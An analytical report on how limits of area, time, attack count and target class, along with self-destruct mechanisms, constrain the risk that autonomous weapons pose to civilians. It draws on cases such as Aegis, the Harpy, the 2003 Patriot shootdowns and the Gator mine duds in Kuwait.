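If d is low enough, even a weapon that stays active for a long time may pose little risk. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, gives the example of the CAPTOR mine in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), which he wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS. The US Navy fielded CAPTOR in 1979. The mine was anchored in deep water, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects under the sea, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

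Area limits are less helpful against targets that move. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched all the water the ship could have reached since launch. A ship capable of 30 knots could be anywhere within 28 kilometres after half an hour, a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. After an hour, the circle is four times as large. A planner must then let the missile search more water, which may contain ferries and fishing boats, or accept that it will often miss the ship.

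A boundary also works only while the weapon can determine its own position, and it does not stop a bus from driving into the area after launch.

### Time

A time limit sets when the weapon may begin to attack and when it must stop. Risk rises in proportion to T in the model, but it may rise faster in practice because the planners' knowledge of the area becomes outdated. Boulanin and colleagues note that civilians may enter the area, or soldiers may surrender, while the weapon is still operating.

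Suppose that troops have cleared a district, so d is zero at launch. People then return at a steady rate, adding one protected object per square kilometre every hour. With s and q as before, half an hour of searching gives about 0.006 expected wrongful attacks, while six hours gives 0.9. Making the search 12 times as long therefore multiplies the expected number of wrongful attacks by 144.

The Pentagon had similar concerns about LOCAAS, a munition the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out about 110 kilometres and search 160 square kilometres for anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. A data link would have let an operator step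 in, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack. LOCAAS already had limits on area, time and target type, so officials seem to have thought these limits were not enough for a weapon with that reach.

A time limit also means little without the search rate. A munition that covers 500 square kilometres per hour scans as many objects in 36 minutes as the one in the example does in six hours. A treaty that allowed every weapon one hour would permit very different levels of risk.

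Deadlines can also increase the risk of false attacks. Kish and colleagues calculated how strictly a munition should match objects to its target template at each point in its flight. If only the chance of hitting the target matters, the munition should become less strict as time runs out, until it attacks everything it meets, a tactic they call "go for broke". When they capped the overall chance of a false attack, the best strictness varied less during the flight, and lower caps brought it closer to constant. In their example, varying the strictness improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4% over the best constant setting. A planner could therefore forbid the munition to relax its matching near the deadline with little loss in its chance of hitting the target.

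### Number of attacks

A cap on attacks makes a weapon stop after a set number of strikes, such as two. In 2019, the British non-profit Article 36 asked governments whether they accepted that users should set this number for each system in an attack.

If errors are independent, a cap on the number of attacks makes little difference, because most of the risk comes from the first wrongful attack, which any cap above zero allows. A weapon with ample ammunition and no real targets to attack is expected to make 0.6 wrongful attacks in six hours. A cap of two reduces this to 0.57, and a cap of one to 0.45.

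A cap is much more useful if the weapon malfunctions badly. Suppose a fault makes it attack everything it detects, including 50 protected objects in half an hour. A cap of two would stop it after two attacks. The cap must keep working even if the rest of the weapon fails. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun, which was not autonomous, went out of control on a firing range and killed nine soldiers. Scharre thinks the cause was probably mechanical. A software cap might not have stopped the gun, but loading fewer rounds would have limited how long it could fire.

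The number of attacks a swarm can make depends on the number of drones as well as the limit on each one. If each of 100 drones may attack once, the swarm may attack 100 times. A commander who wants no more than ten attacks could launch only ten single-shot drones, which is easy to enforce and to count. Alternatively, the commander could launch more drones but authorise only ten to attack, while the others search. However, if the enemy shoots down an authorised drone before it attacks, its authorisation is lost.

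The drones could instead keep a shared count by radio, so that any of them may attack until the group has made ten attacks. This makes better use of the swarm, but jamming can split it into groups that cannot communicate with each other. A drone that is cut off cannot determine whether the others have already made the tenth attack. The cap holds only if such a drone stops attacking, but the ability to keep attacking when jammed is one of the main reasons to make drones autonomous.

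Tight limits on area and time can partly offset a high number of attacks. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each warhead selects its own target. Ideally they cover a patch of about 460 by 150 metres, and they strike within seconds. At the example's density of two protected objects per square kilometre, a patch that size would contain an average of 0.14 protected objects. CNAS points out that approving each attack would take 40 operators. The bomb is safe for civilians only if whoever chose the patch was right about what was in it.

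### When identical weapons make the same error

Armed forces usually buy weapons in large numbers, with the same sensors and software. Scharre warns that a flaw in one is therefore likely to be in all of them. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, told him that every machine of the same type would repeat a mistake in the same situation, whereas another person might judge the situation differently.

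The average in the table does not show this danger. If the 100 single-shot weapons that search for half an hour make independent errors, about five make a wrongful attack, and the chance that more than ten do is only about 1%. But all 100 might share a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions, such as fresh snow. If q is zero on 99 days out of 100 and 0.1 on the remaining day, its average is still 0.001, but on that one day about 99 of the 100 weapons make a wrongful attack.

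This averages about one wrongful attack a day, fewer than the five that independent errors would produce. But a commander might reasonably prefer five wrongful attacks every day to 99 on a rare day, since a single day of mass error could kill many civilians or start a wider war. Tests could also easily miss the flaw, because there is about a 74% chance that it would not appear in thirty days of trials.

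Multiplying one weapon's risk by the number launched is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. Limiting how many weapons are active at once helps more. If the commander launches ten and checks the results before launching the rest, the flaw causes about ten wrongful attacks instead of 99. This works only if someone can see what the first ten hit.

The way weapons search also affects how often they make the same errors. Jacques expected munitions that fly the same path in the same direction to make highly correlated errors, and recommended offset paths and different directions of approach. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, a thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, found that having munitions classify objects jointly significantly reduced the rate of false attacks and made it more stable. Requiring two munitions to agree would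 reduce a q of 0.001 to one in a million if their errors were independent, but would not reduce it at all if they always made the same errors.

### Aegis doctrine statements

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Aegis ship defence system alongside Harpy-class munitions. Both operate within limits that people set in advance, but Aegis operates with a crew present.

Aegis links the radar and weapons of more than eighty US warships. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can track more than 100 targets. Its computer follows rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements, which set how much the system may do by itself against a particular kind of threat. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre and describes four settings:

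- In manual mode, sailors carry out each engagement themselves.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, but a person decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM automates more of the process, but a person must still act before the system fires.
- In Auto-Special, the system fires at any threat that meets the statement's parameters unless someone stops it.

A crew can combine these settings. One statement might require a person to act before the ship fires at an aircraft, while another allows automatic fire at cruise missiles, which may give less warning.

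Officers and senior enlisted sailors start drafting the statements months before a deployment, based on the mission and on intelligence about the region. The captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the statements with the weapons disabled to see whether anything in the area would trigger a launch. No voltage reaches the missiles unless someone turns a key-operated hardware switch to the firing position. In terms of the model, the crew is checking how often its rules would misfire at actual local traffic. A planner who sends a munition over enemy territory usually can't run such a test.

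Only the captain may activate a doctrine statement, though the captain can delegate this power in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. Scharre contrasts this with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot at friendly aircraft in 2003. Patriot operators chose from a handful of modes whose rules others had written years before.

Aegis crews also keep the period of automatic fire very short. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre he was comfortable sailing for months with no statement active. He wanted automatic fire available in case so many missiles attacked that the ten or twelve people on watch could not keep up. In a demonstration of Auto-Special, an officer turned the key to let the system fire, then turned it back as soon as the system had launched its simulated missile. In another run, the crew destroyed the missile in flight.

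Scharre reports that Aegis had no similar accident in the nearly thirty years after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. This is good evidence that limits can work when a crew writes, tests and supervises them. It is much weaker evidence about limits without supervision, because crews seldom activate the statements, and when they do, they keep control of the key. When Scharre asked Galluch about an Aegis left in Auto-Special with nobody on board, Galluch had no ready answer. He said that trusting such a weapon would take a great deal of modelling and testing, and that the first ones would still produce "a Vincennes-like response".

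### The Harpy's area and endurance

A Harpy has no crew beside it to intervene, so the limits set before launch matter more. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes Shelby Smith's description of one model, the Harpy NG, which can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Smith suggests that preset limits on range could help control autonomous weapons without human monitoring.

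With the figures from the earlier example, a single-shot munition that searched for nine hours would have a 59% chance of making a wrongful attack. But those figures are for a weapon that might mistake cars or buses for targets. The Harpy responds to radar signals, so d includes only protected objects that emit them, such as an air-traffic radar at a civilian airport. A sensor that detects radar signals may also search much faster than a camera. Suppose, for illustration, that it covers 1,000 square kilometres per hour and there is one protected emitter per 500 square kilometres. With q still at 0.001, the expected number of wrongful attacks in nine hours is 0.018, a fiftieth of the expected number in the earlier example over the same period.

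That estimate depends on the library of radar signals. If someone has entered a civilian radar's signal as hostile, q for that radar is close to one, and every Harpy with the same library will make the same error. The area limit then matters more, because a boundary that excludes the airport prevents the attack despite the error.

The Harpy can fly for up to nine hours, including the flight to the search area. Planners could limit its search to a much shorter period, such as the ninety minutes when their own aircraft will pass through. This would reduce the risk to civilians, but also some of the weapon's military value. Radar crews who think a Harpy may be overhead have a reason to keep their radars off, which protects the attacker's aircraft even if the Harpy never strikes. If the crews learned that its mission file allowed only ninety minutes, they could wait and then switch the radars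 back on.

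## Limits on the kinds of target

The exposure model treats q, the chance that a weapon wrongly attacks a protected object it detects, as given. A limit on the kinds of target, such as "tanks only", is meant to keep q small. How well it works depends on how closely the weapon's target profile matches the wording of the limit.

### From target class to target profile

An artillery crew chooses a place and a time because it believes the target is there, so the shell doesn't need a description of the target. In *Target Profiles*, a paper for the non-profit Article 36, Richard Moyes (2019) contrasts this with weapons that apply force to a "what". For these weapons, someone must first describe the kind of target in terms that a sensor can measure.

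Landmines are the simplest case. An anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but its pressure plate measures only weight. In Moyes's example, the profile is anything that presses down with more than 10 kilograms, which includes soldiers but also farmers, children and cattle. An anti-vehicle mine might require 150 kilograms. Fewer things match that profile, but a civilian tractor still does.

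For a more advanced weapon, designers pick features that are typical of the class, such as shape, heat or sound, and decide how closely a reading must match them. Neither step can be perfect. A tank under camouflage netting may not show the expected shape, and a tractor with a hot engine may resemble a tank at night. Requiring a closer match makes the weapon miss more real targets, while accepting a looser one makes it attack more things that nobody meant it to attack. Some classes have very distinctive features, and Moyes mentions the sounds of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would reproduce.

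Most target classes also specify that the target must belong to the enemy, which no ordinary sensor can measure. Russia and Ukraine both operate T-72 tanks and S-300 air-defence systems. A profile could identify either type perfectly without showing which side owned the target.

Moyes argues that a commander need not know the sensor values in a profile but must know everything that would trigger an attack, intended or not. Suppose a munition responds to the heat of any vehicle engine, but engineers test it only on armoured vehicles. They may tell the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, which would be true of every test they ran. The commander might then launch it over a road full of cars, unaware that it could attack them too.

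### Radar signals and learned images

The Harpy recognises air-defence radars by their emissions, which are also what puts them in that class, since a radar has to emit to do its job. Sari points out that the SPICE-250 has to rely on a proxy. A tank is a lawful target because of what it is for, and the weapon infers this from the hull and turret, which are a good clue.

A radar library is a list that an engineer can read. Each entry describes a signal, for instance by its frequency and pulse spacing. An analyst can check which entries resemble the signals of civilian radars in a region.

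Engineers build an image classifier differently, by showing a program many labelled pictures and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program then gives any new picture a score for each class, and the weapon treats the object as a target if, for example, the score for "tank" passes a threshold. Nobody specifies which features the program should use. Moyes warns that people may be unable to work out what triggers recognition, and that the objects the program wrongly flags may not look like the target to a person. Analysts therefore have to find the likely mistakes by testing, since they can't list them by thinking about what resembles a tank.

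A weapon like the SPICE-250 must also keep track of the right object between detection and impact. Sari sees a further difficulty if a weapon adjusts its own profiles or thresholds, because it then applies different ones from those people approved. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) goes further and concludes that weapons whose behaviour can change through machine learning after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful. Moyes does not object to new profiles between missions if reviewers have approved them and the commander understands them.

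A narrow physical signature is easier to understand, but it covers fewer targets. A Harpy can't find a radar that is switched off, or a tank, which may emit nothing distinctive. Armed forces that want to find these targets will need image recognition. ARI treats the brittleness and opacity of such systems as design problems rather than operator problems, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It wants certification before the government awards a contract.

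### Why accuracy depends on the place

A classifier's test results do not show how often it will be right in a particular attack, because that also depends on what is in the area.

Suppose an area contains 20 tanks and 980 civilian vehicles, and a classifier detects 95% of tanks but wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles. It will flag 19 tanks and about 20 civilian vehicles. Slightly more than half of the vehicles it flags are civilian, although it classifies about 98% of all the vehicles correctly.

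The general formula is:

share of flagged objects that are real targets = (h × N) / (h × N + f × M)

Here N is the number of real targets, M is the number of other objects, h is the share of real targets that the classifier detects, and f is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. The table shows the same classifier used in three places.

| | 20 tanks, 980 civilian vehicles | 20 tanks, 20 civilian vehicles | No tanks, 1,000 civilian vehicles |
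|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks flagged | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | about 20 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Share of flagged objects that are tanks | about 49% | about 98% | 0% |

Even in the first column, the classifier is far better than picking vehicles at random, since only 2% of them are tanks. But a commander who heard "95% accurate" would hardly expect half the strikes to hit civilian vehicles. In the third column, the intelligence about the tanks' location is wrong and there are none in the area, so every attack is a mistake.

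Designers can raise the threshold. If a stricter setting detected 80% of the tanks and flagged 0.2% of civilian vehicles, the weapon would find 16 tanks and flag about two civilian vehicles in the first area, so about 89% of flagged objects would be tanks. For that share to reach 95% with 19 tanks still detected, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, testers would need to show the classifier roughly 3,000 representative civilian vehicles without a single false alarm.

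A successful first wave worsens the ratio of civilian vehicles to tanks. If it destroys everything it flags, one tank and about 960 civilian vehicles remain. A second wave with the same error rates would flag about 19 civilian vehicles and probably the one tank. If the classifier classifies every remaining vehicle as before, it flags nothing new, but a change of light or viewing angle could easily produce new errors.

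The place also affects f. A false-alarm rate measured among cars in a desert may not hold among snow-covered farm machinery. "Tanks only" is therefore a strict limit in an empty training area or a stretch of front that civilians have left, but a weak one in a town. Planners can't judge a class limit without knowing its area limit.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. People took part in both decisions to fire, but the incidents are still among the best-documented failures of a target profile.

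The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The computer recognised these partly by their speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight matched that of an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for one coming straight at them.

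The British inquiry board called the programmed criteria "very broad", according to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The classification had not malfunctioned, because the aircraft met the programmed criteria even though it was not an anti-radiation missile.

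Several other safeguards failed at the same time. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An encrypted reply would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted code because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

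The crew had about a minute to decide. According to The Cove, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified. The British board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement.

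On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the battery alerted a command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command's published summary did not explain why the aircraft had looked like a much faster missile, and the military disciplined nobody. Because the batteries were of the same type, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

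Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a Pentagon advisory committee, says that in 30 days Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries operating, there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very small chance of error could cause a shootdown. The two friendly aircraft shot down amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the US batteries' 11 engagements. If there had been hundreds of incoming missiles, the same two errors would have been a tiny share of engagements. The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which never came, and recommended more control by operators.

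Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Developers had not fully corrected the problem, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for relying on rote drills.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, though other systems might have prevented it. The British findings suggest that the profile could also have been narrowed before the war, when people had more than a minute to decide. In both cases the operators approved an attack based largely on a label that the computer had already attached, so requiring their approval did little to correct a bad profile.

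### Recent errors and decoys

Crews still mistake friendly aircraft for threats. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The Navy released its findings a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, some of them systemic, and a Houthi volley of drones and anti-ship missiles that came earlier than the crew expected. Scharre had reported that Aegis ships had gone a long time without repeating the Vincennes accident. The Gettysburg carries Aegis, so that record has ended. The case is better evidence about recognition in a crowded sky than about automatic fire.

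A later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait is harder to interpret. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that most observers blamed a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, while anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. An investigation was still under way, so the incident isn't yet evidence of a bad target profile.

These were accidents, but an enemy will also try to cause recognition errors. A decoy is an object built to match a profile without belonging to the class. If an enemy places 20 convincing decoys among the 20 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles in the second column of the table, the classifier flags about 38 objects, and only half are tanks. Destroying a decoy mostly wastes a munition, but it endangers civilians if the decoy stands near them.

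An enemy may also disguise real tanks so that the weapon misses them. If the designers then loosen the profile to find the tanks again, it will match more civilian vehicles. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of spoofing and other countermeasures. The 2% in the example is therefore likely to be optimistic if it comes from trials in which nobody tried to fool the sensor. The ICRC holds that users must understand how a weapon would react to such countermeasures before they launch it.

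### Objects that are military by nature

The ICRC proposes a treaty rule that would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military objectives by nature. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

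Tanks, warships, armoured personnel carriers and fighter jets contribute to military action by their nature. A hill may contribute by its location, and a hotel may contribute by its use while troops are staying there. An object can also contribute by its purpose, which means its intended future use, as with a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

Only the first group suits a fixed target class. A hotel looks the same to a sensor before the troops arrive, during their stay and after they leave, so a profile of the hotel would still match long after the building had become civilian again. Purpose is harder still, because it depends on what the enemy intends. The law also presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian, and a profile that includes such objects reverses this presumption.

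Objects that are military by nature also have fewer civilian lookalikes. The ICRC contrasts a target profile for a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of truck. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature lowers the false-alarm rate in the base-rate example. It also makes an object's legal status more likely to be the same at the strike as at launch.

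The rule would exclude some weapons that armed forces already seem to be trying, such as the Molniya drones that Ukrainian investigators believe pick out objects like propane tanks. A propane tank is not military by nature, even if an army sometimes fuels its vehicles from it.

The restriction has a real military drawback. Soldiers travel in vans, pickups and cars, which are lawful targets while carrying them. Under the ICRC's rule, a weapon could attack one of these vehicles only if its user had chosen that specific vehicle. An army that moved its troops in civilian vehicles would gain some protection from autonomous weapons, but it would put civilians in similar vehicles at greater risk from other weapons.

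An attack on a target of the right class can still be unlawful. A sensor would detect an abandoned tank, or one in a museum, as a tank, but destroying it may offer no military advantage. Sari cites the Dutch jurist Frits Kalshoven, who held that the words about circumstances at the time prevent commanders from relying exclusively on abstract categories. The ICRC says only that the contribution of objects in such classes varies less, and it would also confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. In its example, launching a weapon against enemy troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

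Another idea is to program the weapon with profiles of things it must spare, such as an ambulance with a red cross. This could prevent some mistakes, but Moyes sees a risk that users would treat everything else as a legitimate target, even though the law presumes that unmarked objects are civilian too. Combatants might also paint the emblem on their own vehicles, and attackers would then trust it less.

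### Profiles that represent people

The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack humans directly, meaning those whose target profile represents a person. The ban would not cover a weapon whose profile represents a tank, even though striking the tank will usually kill its crew.

The legal case starts from the fact that a person's status depends on conduct and intent, which sensors can't measure. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects the thief from attack if the plan is to sell them for personal gain, but a thief who takes them to help the enemy loses that protection while taking part in hostilities. The two thefts could look identical. The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a soldier's status can change within seconds.

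Maya Brehm's *Targeting People* (2019), another paper for Article 36, draws on American "signature strikes". In these drone attacks, people chose unidentified targets because their behaviour fitted a pattern the attackers associated with militants. Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not justify an attack, even together with clothing, gestures, height and location. She also warns that profiles may in effect count men of military age as fighters. As in the base-rate example, civilians would usually far outnumber fighters in a town, and many would share whatever features the profile used.

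Brehm's other argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. She objects to a process that reduces people to sensor data and kills them without anyone considering them as individuals. She argues that this wrongs enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and leaves the attacker unable to give a proper reason why this particular person died. A critic can reply that artillery crews also kill soldiers they never see as individuals, and that those soldiers are no better off than soldiers killed by an autonomous weapon. Brehm's argument is strongest where the alternative to the weapon is a person who would look at the target and might decide not to fire.

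Supporters of a ban can point to precedents. States have prohibited blinding laser weapons, and many have banned anti-personnel mines while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal.

Brehm discusses two replies to the argument about mistakes. The first is that users could clear civilians from an area and control access to it, so that nearly everyone the weapon encountered would be a fighter. She answers that anyone found inside would then have to show that they were not a target, when the attacker should have to justify the attack. Clearing the area would also not protect a wounded soldier inside it. The second reply is that future weapons may distinguish fighters from civilians better than people can. Brehm distrusts this because it relies on technology that nobody has specified and treats legal judgement as computation. Image recognition has improved a great deal since she wrote, but it still can't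 reveal an intention that has no visible sign.

States that oppose new prohibitions, including the United States, have argued more generally that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. Applied to weapons that target people, the argument is that enemy infantry are lawful targets and that a weapon which picks them out might harm fewer bystanders than a barrage on the same trench. This is a serious argument when no civilians are near the trench, but it is much weaker in a town. American policy still treats people differently from equipment. Directive 3000.09 exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from a special senior review only if they select equipment. The directive does not forbid weapons that select people, but they would need the review.

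A German army position paper from October 2019 takes an intermediate position. Brehm reports that it raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons primarily intended for use against people, but excluded weapons that serve several purposes. That exclusion could be very wide, because a drone that can recognise both vehicles and people may attack either, depending on its mission file. The ICRC's wording, "designed or used", would cover such a drone whenever someone used it against people.

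The ICRC argues that a ban would be most effective before such weapons exist, and says that autonomous weapons are at present used against objects. The second claim is already out of date if Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 attack near Bakhmut is accurate.

Any ban would also have to consider what can trigger a weapon, not just the name of its target class. Moyes recalls that diplomats working on landmines worried about anti-vehicle mines with very sensitive fuses, because a person could set them off. The manufacturer might honestly call such a mine an anti-vehicle weapon, but its target profile would still include people. Similarly, a drone set to attack "heat sources" might attack a soldier, a shepherd or a campfire.

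## Weapons that destroy or disable themselves

Limits on area, time and targets will often leave a weapon in the air with a live warhead and nothing it may attack, and it must eventually come down. Governments have faced the same problem with sea mines, landmines and cluster munitions. They wrote rules on how such weapons must become harmless, and there is some evidence from later wars of how often the mechanisms meant to disarm or destroy them fail.

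### Three mechanisms

The main rules for self-destructing landmines are in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol took effect in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996). It defines three ways a munition can destroy or disable itself.

The first is self-destruction. The protocol's text, held by the National Security Archive, describes an "automatically-functioning mechanism which secures the destruction" of the munition. In a mine, this is usually a timer that sets off the main charge. If the timer, circuit or detonator fails, the mine may stay armed on the ground. Even when the mechanism works, the explosion can injure anyone nearby.

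Self-neutralization makes the munition inoperable without destroying it. For example, a spring might push a barrier between the detonator and the main charge. This avoids an explosion, but a stuck spring leaves the munition live, and people usually can't tell from the outside whether the barrier has moved.

A self-deactivating weapon stops working when an essential component, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted. A mine that needs electricity to fire can't work as designed once its battery is flat. The method fails if the battery lasts longer than expected. The explosive also remains in the mine, so something other than the fuze could still set it off.

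Letting a mine's battery run down is a safer default than relying on a self-destruction charge, because nothing has to act at the right moment. A broken wire can stop the charge from firing and may leave the mine armed. If the broken wire instead connects the battery to the whole circuit, the break disables the timer and the fuze together. Many train brakes follow the same principle, with air pressure holding them off so that a leak stops the train.

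A dead battery disables a mine only if the fuze needs power from it. The American M-14 anti-personnel mine has a mechanical fuze and can stay active for years. Batteries also take a long time to run down. The US Army's mine programme office gives 90 to 120 days for American self-destructing mines, which is far too long for civilians who want to return to a field. Designers therefore use a timer that destroys the mine within hours or days, and rely on the battery running down only if the timer fails.

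### Rules from 1907 to 2008

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 already required some weapons to become harmless by themselves. Its first article, reproduced by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, forbids:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their layer's control;
- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings;
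- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark.

One rule applies after a loss of control, another after a loss of position, and the third after a miss. All three events can happen to a drone. The convention prescribes the result and leaves the mechanism to the designer, but it does not set an acceptable failure rate.

The Technical Annex of Amended Protocol II added numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Makers must design and build these mines so that no more than 10% of "activated mines" fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it. With both features combined, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still "function as a mine" after 120 days. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup only "to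 the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no percentages for them.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions takes a different approach. It bans bombs and shells that scatter small explosive submunitions, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets five criteria. As *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010) sets them out, the munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each submunition must:

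- weigh more than four kilograms;
- be "designed to detect and engage a single target object";
- have an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- have an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The second of these requirements is striking in a debate about autonomous weapons because the drafters treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. They did so because older submunitions explode wherever they land. They also required both electronic features but didn't say how often either must work, so a manufacturer could meet the definition with a mechanism that often fails. The limits on number and weight still restrict how many duds one munition can leave.

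### What the backup has to achieve

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate. Under the Technical Annex, up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, but only 10 may still function after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable 990 of them, or 99%. More reliable timers lower this requirement. If only 2% of the timers failed, 200 mines would remain, and the backup would have to disable 95% of them.

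An engineer can test batteries separately and show that 99% run down on time. That result applies to the surviving mines only if battery failures are independent of timer failures. A single fault might both stop the timer and reduce the current the circuit draws, so the mines with failed timers would have the longest-lasting batteries. If 5% of the surviving mines' batteries lasted too long, 50 mines would still function after 120 days, five times the limit.

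The US Department of Defense has claimed much higher reliability than the protocol requires. It put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99% and that of battery exhaustion at more than 99.999%. If the failures were independent, both would occur in fewer than one mine in a billion. In 2020, the department's *Landmine Policy* gave the chance that a mine stays active beyond its set period as "6 in 1 million", which is at least 6,000 times as high as the chance of two independent failures. The department did not publish the calculation, so it is unclear whether the figure allowed for causes that could make both mechanisms fail or measured something else.

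### Duds in Kuwait

American forces reported scattering about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly all were Gator mines, which aircraft drop in a mixture of anti-tank and anti-personnel types. Their timers ran for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. At the Pentagon's claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 mines would have failed to self-destruct.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, compared this claim with the records of Conventional Munitions Systems, a clearance company. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), the company reported finding 1,977 American mine duds in one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors.

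The Department of Defense replied that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused different mine systems. CMS had reported 746 duds of an artillery-fired anti-tank mine called RAAM, but American guns had fired only 432 RAAM mines. Nobody has resolved that contradiction. The sector also contained about 118,000 duds from other American submunitions. If CMS had mistaken 1% of those for mines, they would make up more than half of the dud mines it reported.

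An error that large seems unlikely, though. Most of the other duds were Rockeye bomblets, which are shaped like darts and don't look much like mines. CMS employed about 150 retired American bomb-disposal specialists, and Kuwait paid the company for the area it cleared rather than for each item it found. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines visited the operation and thought its records were thorough and accurate.

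The comparison also holds without the disputed artillery mines. CMS reported 1,046 Gator duds, which is 0.9% of the 116,770 Gator mines that aircraft dropped across the whole theatre. That is about 90 times the claimed rate, even though the count excludes duds from Iraq and the other six sectors. It is still well below the protocol's 10%, although data from the missing sectors could change that.

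GAO also collected other American figures, which vary widely partly because they count different things.

| Source of the figure | Failure rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon claim | 0.01% | Mines that fail to self-destruct |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2–5% | Mines that fail to self-destruct as intended |
| Army study of RAAM, 2000 | Over 7% with short timers, over 10% with long ones | Duds |
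| Test of the Volcano mine system | 66 of 564, or about 12% | Several kinds of failure |
| Gator duds that CMS reported | 0.9% | Duds in one sector, as a share of all Gator mines dropped |

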